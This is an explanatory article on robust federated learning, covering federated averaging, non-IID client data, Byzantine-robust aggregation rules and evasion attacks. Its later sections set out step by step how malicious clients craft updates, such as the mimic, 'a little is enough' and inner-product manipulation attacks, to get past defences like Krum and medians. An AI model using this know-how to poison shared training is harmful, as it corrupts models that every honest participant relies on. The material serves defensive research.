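# Robust federated learning with differing client data, malicious participants and adversarial examples

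## What is federated learning, and what can go wrong in it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server coordinates the training. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and an algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), that much later work builds on. Keeping raw data such as photographs or patient records with the client helps protect it, though an update can still leak some of it. It also prevents the server from inspecting what a client trained on.

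### One round of federated averaging

FedAvg repeats the same round hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The server picks some clients at random, say 10 out of 100, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, w).
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss (a measure of the model's error) rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It may go through its data several times.
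3. Each client returns its new parameters, or the difference from the old ones, which amounts to the same thing.
4. The server averages what it receives and weights each client by the size of its dataset. A client with 600 examples counts three times as much as one with 200. The average is the model for the next round.

The procedure aims to minimise a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

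Here Fₖ(w) is the model's average loss on the nₖ examples of client k, and n is the number of examples across all clients. The sum equals the average loss over all the clients' data pooled together. Federated learning therefore aims for the same model as central training, but whether FedAvg reaches it is an open question.

If every client takes part and takes a single step on its full dataset, the server's average equals one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. FedAvg instead has clients take many steps between averages, because communication is slow compared with local computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues used FedAvg to reach 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 steps, each of which would require a round of communication in a federated system. However, they had assigned the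 images to clients at random.

### When clients' data differ

If the data is divided among clients at random, it is IID (independent and identically distributed). Each client's dataset is then a representative sample of all the data, and its loss equals the overall loss on average. Real clients' data is rarely IID. When data is non-IID, or heterogeneous, one client's loss may be a very poor estimate of the overall loss.

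*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies the ways clients' data can differ by what varies. Under label skew, clients hold different proportions of the classes. For example, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos. Under feature skew, the same class looks different from client to client, as when people write the same words with different slants. Clients may also attach different labels to the same input, or hold very different amounts of data.

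Experimenters usually take an ordinary dataset and split it unevenly by label. Suppose we divide 200 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, between clients A and B. A random split gives each client about 50 of each animal. A split by shards, with one label per client, gives A all the cats and B all the dogs. A model that always predicts "cat" is then perfect on A's data, and one that always predicts "dog" is perfect on B's, but each misclassifies all of the other client's photographs. In the original shard experiment, McMahan and colleagues sorted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had examples of only two digits. They called this partition pathological and meant it as a stress test.

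Dirichlet sampling produces splits in between. Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of shares that add up to one, such as 85% cats and 15% dogs for client A. A concentration parameter, α, controls how uneven the shares are. In the setup of Hsu, Qi and Brown's *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), a very large α gives every client the same mix of classes, and an α near zero gives each client a single class. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) and the medical-imaging study *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still use the method, both with α = 0.5.

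Papers define α differently, so accuracies that two papers report at α = 0.5 may be for quite different problems. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten equally common classes each gets a parameter of 0.05. That works out to two random images from one client belonging to the same class 70% of the time on average. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives each class the full 0.5, which lowers the figure to 25%, compared with 10% for IID data. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) draws each class's split across clients instead of each client's mix of classes, which also leaves clients with unequal amounts of data.

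Shards and Dirichlet draws by label both simulate little besides label skew. Two hospitals' data can also differ because their scanners produce different-looking images of the same disease, and results from label-skewed CIFAR-10 may not carry over to that case.

### Client drift

Heterogeneity harms training during the local steps, when each client's model moves towards the one that suits that client's data. The longer a client trains alone, the further its model moves. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*.

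The effect shows up even in a model with one parameter. Suppose client A's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and client B's is (3/2)(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4 and rises more steeply. With equal amounts of data, the best shared value is w = 3. Suppose FedAvg starts there, with a step size of 0.1. After one local step, A is at 2.7 and B is at 3.3, so the average is still 3. After ten local steps, A is at 1.05 and B is at 3.97, so the average has moved away from the best value to 2.51. More rounds of ten local steps move it further away, and it settles at about 2.39. If the clients trained until they stopped improving, each would reach its own optimum, and the average would be 2.

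Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that FedAvg cannot entirely avoid this trade-off. For some smooth, bowl-shaped losses, its error after R rounds is at least of the order of G²/(μR²), where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ and μ how sharply the losses curve. The bound holds even if every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients without sampling noise. Their remedy, SCAFFOLD, has each client estimate how its direction differs from the average and correct each local step accordingly. The client has to store its estimate between rounds, which is reasonable for a hospital but less so for a phone that may take part only once.

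The original MNIST experiments show how much drift can matter in practice. On IID data, taking five full-dataset steps per round instead of one cut the number of rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy from 626 to 179. On the two-digit shards, the same change raised it from 483 to 1,000. Smaller batches did help on the shards, so extra local work can still be useful when client data differ, but it can also slow training.

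Differences between clients' data can reduce accuracy as well as speed. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) split CIFAR-10 among ten clients. Compared with central training, FedAvg lost up to 51 percentage points of accuracy when each client held one class, and about 15 when each held two. They then varied the skew gradually, measuring it as the sum of the gaps between a client's class shares and the population's, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1.8 when a client holds one class out of ten. Accuracy fell only from 81% at 0 to 78% at 1.08, then dropped to 44% at 1.8.

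Some of the accuracy lost to skewed data can be recovered. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, with 100 clients of 500 images each, they raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9% by adding momentum at the server. With momentum, each change to the model also includes a decaying sum of earlier changes. The clients' data were still equally skewed, so much of the shortfall must have come from the optimisation method. Data that are naturally divided among clients can also be easier to train on than data split artificially. When McMahan and colleagues trained a language model on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, their best setting reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 for a shuffled version of the same text. They suspected that a few roles with very many lines made local training unusually productive.

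### Two attacks

Up to this point every client has followed the protocol, and nobody has tampered with the inputs. Each assumption can fail separately.

A Byzantine client is a participant that may send the server any update, either because it is malicious or because its hardware is broken. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) adopts the standard model, in which a fixed fraction δ of the clients is Byzantine. These clients can collude, and may even know the state of every other client. A plain average gives no protection against them. If nine equally weighted clients each want to raise a parameter by 1 and the tenth sends −19, the average is −1, so one client has reversed the direction of the update. The server cannot inspect the data behind the −19. Heterogeneous data makes Byzantine updates harder to identify, because an honest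 client with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

An evasion attacker targets the finished model without interfering with training. The attacker uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed within a small fixed bound so that the model misclassifies them. On CIFAR-10, a common bound lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute which small changes do the most harm. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the model's answers. White-box access is easy to get in FedAvg because the server sends the complete model to every client it selects.

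Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them. Zhang and colleagues report a federated CIFAR-10 model with 85.81% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against a 40-step white-box attack. A centrally trained model had 94.26% clean accuracy and also 0% robust accuracy, so federation did not create the weakness.

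Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack and perturbation bound, and a stronger attack can lower it. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) tested models trained on handwritten characters from 3,500 users and found that robust accuracy fell by a further 10 to 20% when the attack used more steps and 40 random starting points.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists the two threats separately, as model poisoning and evasion. It classifies attacks by criteria such as the stage at which they happen and what the attacker knows and can do.

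| | Byzantine client | Evasion attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A participant in training, malicious or faulty | Anyone who can submit an input |
| When | During training | After training |
| What changes | The update, and through it everyone's model | The input; the model stays as it was |
| Access | Sends updates; may collude and know other clients' states | The parameters, or only the model's answers |
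| Defence | Robust aggregation, at the server | Adversarial training, at the clients |

The table lists corrupting the training and using adversarial examples separately, but the same party can do both. A malicious client has a copy of the model, which it can use to prepare adversarial examples.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. In adversarial training, clients craft adversarial examples from their own data and train on them with the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues' method, DBFAT (Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training), is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, the surface where the model's predicted class changes. It has no defence against malicious clients. In the tests, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and averaged their parameters.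 All the clients were honest, so the results are evidence only about evasion.

A defence against malicious clients cannot be assumed to protect against adversarial examples, and vice versa. Zizzo and colleagues used plain FedAvg to train a model on the handwritten characters, and it had 82.61% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. A robust aggregation rule would have had no attacker to exclude, since every client was honest and trained on ordinary data.

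Adversarial training changes what honest clients do but does not constrain malicious ones. In a separate MNIST experiment, Zizzo and colleagues combined it with an aggregation rule that discards values far from the median, and robust accuracy reached 92.82% when all 51 clients were honest. When 24 of them were malicious, robust accuracy peaked at 46.20% and then dropped quickly. Clean accuracy was still 93.98%, so monitoring it alone would have revealed little of the problem.

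## How can a server combine updates when some may be malicious?

A robust aggregation rule compares the clients' updates with one another before any of them affects the model. The classic rules date from 2017 to 2020, and later methods often reuse or modify them. The early analyses mostly assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so that their updates differ only by sampling noise. The rules can fail badly when clients' data differ.

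Below, n is the number of clients that send an update, f is the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for (so δ = f/n), d is the number of model parameters, and xᵢ is client i's update.

### One client can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can force an average to equal any vector it likes. The proof covers every fixed weighted sum Σλᵢxᵢ in which no weight is zero. If client n wants the result to be U, it sends

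xₙ = (U − λ₁x₁ − … − λₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a sixth client wants the average to be −5. It sends −35.2, which makes the average (5.2 − 35.2)/6 = −5. The attacker needs to know the other updates to get exactly −5, but sending a very large number without knowing them would also ruin the round.

If two malicious clients join the same five honest ones and both send 10, the average rises from 1.04 to 3.6.

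The server could instead select one of the seven updates, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this works against one malicious client but not against two that collude. In the example, one attacker could send 11 and the other 60.8, which is too far from the other values to be selected but raises the average of all seven to exactly 11. The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects the 11.

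### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, leaves distant updates out of the comparison. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to xᵢ

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With seven clients and f = 2, each score sums the squared distances to an update's three nearest neighbours. For an honest 1.0, these are the other 1.0, the 0.9 and the 1.1, so it scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This is the lowest score, so Krum selects 1.0. The 1.1 scores 0.03, the 0.9 scores 0.06 and the 1.2 scores 0.09. Each 10 is at distance zero from the other 10, but its next two neighbours are honest updates far away, so it scores about 157.

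Krum can still select a malicious update, but only if it is close to the honest ones. Each honest update has f + 1 other updates that are not among its neighbours. Only f clients are malicious, so at least one of those excluded updates is honest, and every neighbour is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest score. A selected malicious update must score no higher than any honest update, and at least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest. This number must be at least one, so Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3.

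The guarantee also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise in honest gradients. For seven clients and f = 2, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the gradient to be more than 7.3 times as large as the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches an optimum, so the condition will eventually fail.

Krum also wastes most of the honest clients' work because it uses only one update. MultiKrum, an extension in the same paper, averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it averages the five honest values in the example and gets 1.04.

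### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the clients' values for that parameter:

[x̂]ₖ = median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ)

For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the largest βn and smallest βn values and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. β must be at least δ so that the trimmed mean can discard every malicious value even if they are all at the same extreme.

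In the example, the median is the fourth-lowest of the seven values, which is 1.1. A trimmed mean that cuts two values from each end averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and also gives 1.1. It drops both 10s, but also the two lowest honest values. Both results are therefore slightly above the honest average of 1.04. If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are.

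Yin and colleagues also worked out how far the final model would be from the best one. Suppose each client has N examples from the same distribution. For losses that curve upwards everywhere, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. No method can do better than this rate. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the first is the effect of the malicious clients. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10% of clients malicious, both terms equal 0.01, so the attack roughly doubles the error. The median has an additional error of order 1/N, which matters mainly if there are more clients than examples per client.

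These rates depend on assumptions about the shape of the noise, such as a limit on how skewed it is. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that when the only assumption is a bound on the gradients' covariance, the error of both rules can grow with √d. For example, an error of 0.001 in each of a million parameters gives a Euclidean distance of 1. Taking the median of each parameter separately can also produce an update unlike any that a client sent. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged.

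### Geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space. It is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of distances to all the updates:

z = argmin Σ αᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖

The weights αᵢ can reflect the sizes of the clients' datasets. Because the distances are not squared, a malicious client gains no extra influence by sending a more extreme value. The rule tolerates malicious clients as long as they hold less than half the total weight. With only one parameter and equal weights, the rule gives the ordinary median, so the exact answer in the example is again 1.1.

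With more parameters there is no simple formula, and the server has to approximate. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, a classical method that repeats two steps:

1. Give each client the weight βᵢ = αᵢ / max(ν, ‖z − xᵢ‖), where z is the current estimate.
2. Replace z with the weighted average Σβᵢxᵢ / Σβᵢ.

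The small constant ν, set to 10⁻⁶ in the paper, prevents division by zero. If we start from the mean of 3.6, the honest clients get weights of about 0.4 and the malicious ones about 0.16, so the next estimate is 2.28. The two after that are 1.58 and 1.28.

Pillutla and colleagues chose this method partly for privacy. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see an average but none of the individual updates. Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need the individual updates, but Weiszfeld's algorithm needs only weighted averages, so the server can run it through the existing protocol. Three iterations were usually enough, so the method needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg.

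However, the clients must compute their own weights βᵢ, and the method assumes that even corrupted clients do this correctly. A corrupted client may send any update but must follow the aggregation procedure, which makes it weaker than a Byzantine client. In the tests, the geometric median kept training from diverging when corrupted clients sent updates that reversed the average. The same attack made FedAvg diverge in all but one mild case. The advantage was smaller when clients had corrupted data. The geometric median improved a linear model, but the neural networks performed about as well with FedAvg.

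### Bulyan

Rules that measure the distance between whole updates can miss a large change to a single parameter in a large model. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the Euclidean distance between them is 10. A malicious update that matches one of them except in one parameter, where it differs by 10, is also at distance 10 from that update. A rule such as Krum may accept it, although an error of that size could do serious damage.

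*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address this weakness. Bulyan first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the update it picks into a selection set, until the set has n − 2f members. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. If an update with one extreme value looks normal overall and passes the first stage, the second stage removes that value.

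Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it can tolerate just under a quarter of clients being malicious. Tolerating the two malicious clients in the running example would take at least 11 clients, but the example has only seven. With n = 7 and f = 2, the first stage would select three updates and the second would have to average −1 of them.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can move the result. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed it as a cheaper alternative to rules that select a central update. The server starts from a reference point v, by default the previous round's result, and computes

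v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server leaves any update within distance τ of v unchanged. For any other update, it shortens the difference from v to length τ and keeps its direction. One client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n.

Suppose v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5 in the example. The honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The two malicious differences of 9 become 0.5 each, so the result is 1.0 + 1.2/7 ≈ 1.17. With τ = 10, no difference would exceed the radius, so the result would be the plain average, 3.6. A very small radius would stop the honest clients from moving the model much. In Karimireddy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, final accuracy was stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000.

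Their proof covers only δ ≤ 0.1, and its constants are large. At δ = 0.1, it allows the result to be about 20 times as far from the honest average as two honest updates typically are from each other. They did not try to optimise the constants, so the rule may be much better than the proof shows.

The amount of computation the rules need differs mainly in how it grows with the number of clients. Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of updates, which is 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients but about 50 million for 10,000.

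| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Server computation, approximately | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | nd | 3.6 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | n²(d + log n) | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | nd | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the number cut from each end | nd log n, with sorting | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | Less than half the total weight | nd per iteration | 1.1 (1.28 after three iterations) |
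| Bulyan, using Krum | n ≥ 4f + 3 | n²d | Needs at least 11 clients |
| Centred clipping | Proof for up to 10% | nd per iteration | 1.17, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5 |

### What counts as a robust aggregator?

The tolerated number of malicious clients says when a rule's output stays within bounds, but not how good the output is. A rule that always returned zero would tolerate any number of attackers and teach the model nothing. A useful definition therefore has to compare the output with the honest clients' average. In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a robust aggregator if

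E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

- x̂ is the rule's output and x̄ is the average of the honest updates.
- E is the expected value, since the updates depend on random samples of data and the rule itself may be random.
- δ is the Byzantine fraction. The bound has to hold up to some maximum δ, which is below one half.
- ρ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates.
- c is a constant that belongs to the rule. A smaller c means a more accurate rule.

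In the example, the average squared distance between two honest values is 0.026, and δ = 2/7. The median's squared error is 0.0036, which satisfies the bound with c of about 0.5. The plain average would require c of about 880, and no fixed c would work for every attack, because attackers can send arbitrarily large numbers.

If there are no malicious clients, δ is zero and the rule must return the exact average. If all honest updates are identical, ρ² is zero and the rule must return that shared update. The median fails the first requirement, and so the definition. Without the two attackers, the median of the five honest values is 1.0, but their average is 1.04. Krum and the geometric median also fail this requirement. Averaging the updates in small random groups before applying one of these rules, a step called bucketing, fixes the problem.

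The middle of a set of updates can be far from their average. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest clients that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct average is near zero, but Krum, the median and Bulyan always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. They also trained on a version of MNIST in which each class had half as many images as the one before. There were no attackers, and every client drew from the same mix of images, one at a time. The median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes, because they treated gradients from the other eight classes as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

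The definition also requires the rule to work without knowing ρ². Centred clipping does not meet this requirement because a suitable τ depends on ρ². The server can often assume a fixed δ, but ρ² changes during training as the model and gradients change. Suppose the server sets τ = 0.5 when honest updates are about 0.5 apart. If those updates later come within 0.01 of each other, two malicious clients out of seven can still shift the result by 0.14 per clipping step, many times the honest spread. A rule that adapts to ρ² would reduce how far attackers can shift the result as honest updates become more similar. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple formula for τ that worked well in their tests, but they describe choosing τ automatically as an open problem.

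### Small biases accumulate over many rounds

Training can fail even when the rule for combining updates limits the damage in every round. *Fall of Empires* (2019), which introduced one attack of this kind, gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, a value sent by an honest client, but the honest average is +0.1, so using the median moves the model in the wrong direction. One such step does little harm, but the attackers can repeat it every round.

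Malicious clients can also send updates that are harder to detect. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1, and honest gradients vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of the clients are malicious and always send −0.9, one standard deviation below the true gradient. If the noise is normally distributed, about a third of honest values are at least that far from the true gradient, so no single malicious value looks suspicious. A server that accepts every update gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.1 on average, which has the wrong sign. Over many rounds, the honest noise cancels out but the malicious bias accumulates, so the model steadily gets worse.

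Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds has this problem, because it cannot detect that the same clients send values that are too low every time. For some simple, bowl-shaped losses, its error stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts, where σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the curvature of the loss. The result covers Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, even when all clients' data come from the same distribution.

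Their remedy is client-side momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) gᵢ + β mᵢ

The number β is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the β of the trimmed mean. The running average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, or about 100 when β = 0.99. If the model changes slowly over that time, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the honest values from 1 to 0.1 or less. A malicious value that is off by 1 is then at least ten standard deviations from the truth, and a robust rule can limit its effect. The attackers could reduce their offset to 0.1 to stay hidden, but the combined gradient would then be 0.08, which points in the right direction.

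Momentum at the server, which Hsu and colleagues used to improve accuracy on skewed data, would not have this effect because it averages results that already contain the bias. The smoothing has to happen before the server compares the clients' updates.

With client-side momentum and any robust aggregator, the bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), where n is the number of clients and δ is the fraction that are malicious. The bound goes to zero as training continues, so attackers can no longer keep the model away from a point where the gradient is zero, but they can still slow it down. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, 1/n + δ is 0.11, compared with 0.01 when none are, so reaching the same bound takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

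Karimireddy and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most attacks and 11 in one. Without momentum, an attack based on small biases substantially reduced accuracy for every rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case, often with accuracy close to that of training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers only up to 10% malicious clients, so the support for the rule at 20% and 44% is experimental.

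The analysis assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout training. If the malicious group could change every round, the clients' histories would be useless and the lower bound would apply to every method. Attackers could try to do this by rejoining under new identities, which the server can make harder by registering participants in advance. Like SCAFFOLD, momentum relies on what a client stores between rounds, so it works best if clients take part regularly.

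### Which rules are still in use?

Several of these rules are still standard. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) lists Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean among the main defences, and classes Bulyan and bucketing as additions that make another rule more robust. It does not list centred clipping. *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a different defence, describes Bulyan in detail in its appendix. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) tests new versions of Bulyan that work on one layer of the network at a time or compare the directions of updates.

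Practitioners now tend to prefer MultiKrum to the original Krum. In the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite, it was more robust and faster to train. They gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, using a definition from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) called (f, κ)-robustness, which they describe as the currently accepted one. A rule meets this definition if, for every group of n − f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance, which is the mean squared distance of its members from that average. The condition covers every such group because the server does not know which one is honest.

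This definition allows some error even when there are no attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* proved that a slightly modified Krum satisfies it with κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is still 6 when f is zero. Krum can therefore be robust in this sense even though it fails the definition with cδρ².

Bareilles and colleagues' results give stronger guarantees for both rules. With 100 clients, of which five are malicious, their formulas guarantee a κ of at most about 6.2 for Krum and 1.9 for MultiKrum when it averages 95 updates. However, their lower limit for Krum in the same setting is about 1.1, so Krum could still be better than MultiKrum in the worst case. The evidence for preferring MultiKrum still comes largely from experiments.

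## Why do differences between clients' data break these rules?

Most robust rules look for an update that resembles the majority of the others. When clients hold different data, there may be no single update that represents them all, so the rule can fail even if every client is honest.

### Failure without an attacker

In the earlier example, honest clients sent +1 or −1 at random. Karimireddy and colleagues' paper on bucketing instead gives each client a fixed value. Suppose 11 clients want to estimate one number, and six hold +1 while five hold −1. The average is about 0.09, but Krum and both medians return +1 every time.

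The error carries over to training. If a client with the value a has the loss ½(w − a)², its gradient is w − a. The median of the 11 gradients is w − 1, so training stops at w = 1, which minimizes the loss of the six clients with the value 1. With averaging, it would stop at 0.09. The five clients with −1 take part in every round but have no effect on the model.

If each client instead drew +1 or −1 at random, larger batches would solve the problem. The average of 100 such draws is typically within about 0.1 of zero, so the clients' updates would nearly agree. But a client that holds only +1 sends +1 however large its batch is. Client-side momentum does not help either, because it only averages a client's gradients with its own earlier ones.

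Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST with no attackers and 20 clients (24 according to the paper's appendix). As in their earlier MNIST test, each digit was about half as common as the one before. But this time they sorted the images by label and cut them into equal parts, one per client, so about half the clients held only the most common digit. The seven rarest digits made up an eighth of the images, and only about three clients had any of them.

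When clients' data differed, averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and centred clipping 98.78%, but Krum reached only 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. On IID data, all five rules reached at least 97.7%.

The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised the top three about 88%. The models trained with medians had therefore learned little beyond the two or three most common digits. With data this imbalanced, a model can reach 80% accuracy and still fail completely on most of the classes.

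Centred clipping may have done well because the radius of 10 used in this test was large enough to leave most updates unchanged. If so, the rule was close to plain averaging, and its high accuracy is not evidence that it would resist an attack.

### The mimic attack

Attackers can create a similar imbalance on purpose. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. Suppose ten honest clients send +1, ten other honest clients send −1, and five malicious clients copy one of the +1s. The honest clients' average is 0. The plain average of all 25 values is 0.2, but Krum and both medians return 1.

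A filter cannot detect the copies by their content, because an honest client sent the same update. The server could search for exact duplicates, but it could not identify which of the six was the original, and discarding all six would also exclude an honest client. The attackers could also add a little noise to each copy so that no two were identical.

Attackers can copy any honest client, but copying an unusual one does more damage. In Karimireddy and colleagues' attack, the malicious clients first observe the honest updates for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which those updates vary most. They then copy the client whose update lies furthest along that direction. This requires access to the other clients' updates.

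The test used 25 clients, five of them malicious, and a version of MNIST in which every digit was equally common. Training ran for 600 steps instead of the 4,500 in the test without attackers, so even plain averaging on IID data reached only about 93% accuracy.

| Rule | Accuracy under the mimic attack, IID data | Accuracy under the mimic attack, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
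| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Repeating one client's update does little harm on IID data, because the update reflects a fair sample of everyone's data, but on non-IID data it may reflect only a single digit. Plain averaging did better than every robust rule because five copies can only raise the copied client's weight in the average from 5% to 24%, whereas with Krum they can determine which update the server uses.

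### Hiding within the spread of honest updates

Malicious clients can also invent updates that no honest client sent but that are no further from the average than honest ones. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes two well-known attacks of this kind with one formula:

malicious update = ḡ + λa

Here ḡ is an estimate of the average honest gradient, a is the direction of the attack and λ is its strength. In the "a little is enough" attack, a is the negative of each parameter's standard deviation across honest updates. In inner-product manipulation, a is −ḡ.

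**A little is enough.** Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, choose the strength of the attack as follows:

1. For each parameter, the malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values. If the data is IID, they can do this from their own data.
2. They calculate how many honest clients they need to form a majority, s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
3. They find the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. About s honest clients should then have values beyond μ + zσ.
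4. They all send μ + zσ. By symmetry, μ − zσ works equally well.

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 2 and z is about 1.75. If two honest values lie above the malicious value and the other 24 lie below it, the malicious value is the median.

The attack also works against Krum, because small changes to many parameters add up to a short distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical honest update is then about 10 away from the average, and two honest updates are about 14 apart. A malicious update that differs from the average by half a standard deviation in every parameter is only 5 away from it and about 11 from each honest update, so Krum will select it over the honest ones.

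Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients and IID data. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. When 20% of the clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a form of trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative falls, so Krum ended at about 20% accuracy. Plain averaging did best again, because including the honest clients' updates in the average reduced the shift to a fifth of its size.

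Gradient descent reduces the loss only if the combined update points broadly the same way as the true gradient, so that their inner product is positive. The **inner-product manipulation** attack in *Fall of Empires* makes this inner product negative by having every malicious client send −εḡ, where ḡ is the average of the honest clients' updates and ε is a positive number.

A large ε works well against the median because it puts every malicious value on the far side of the honest ones, but a small ε works better against Krum because the malicious updates have to stay close to honest ones. In the paper's example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because its score of 0.0244 is lower than the best honest score, 0.0304 for the value 0. The honest average is about 0.22.

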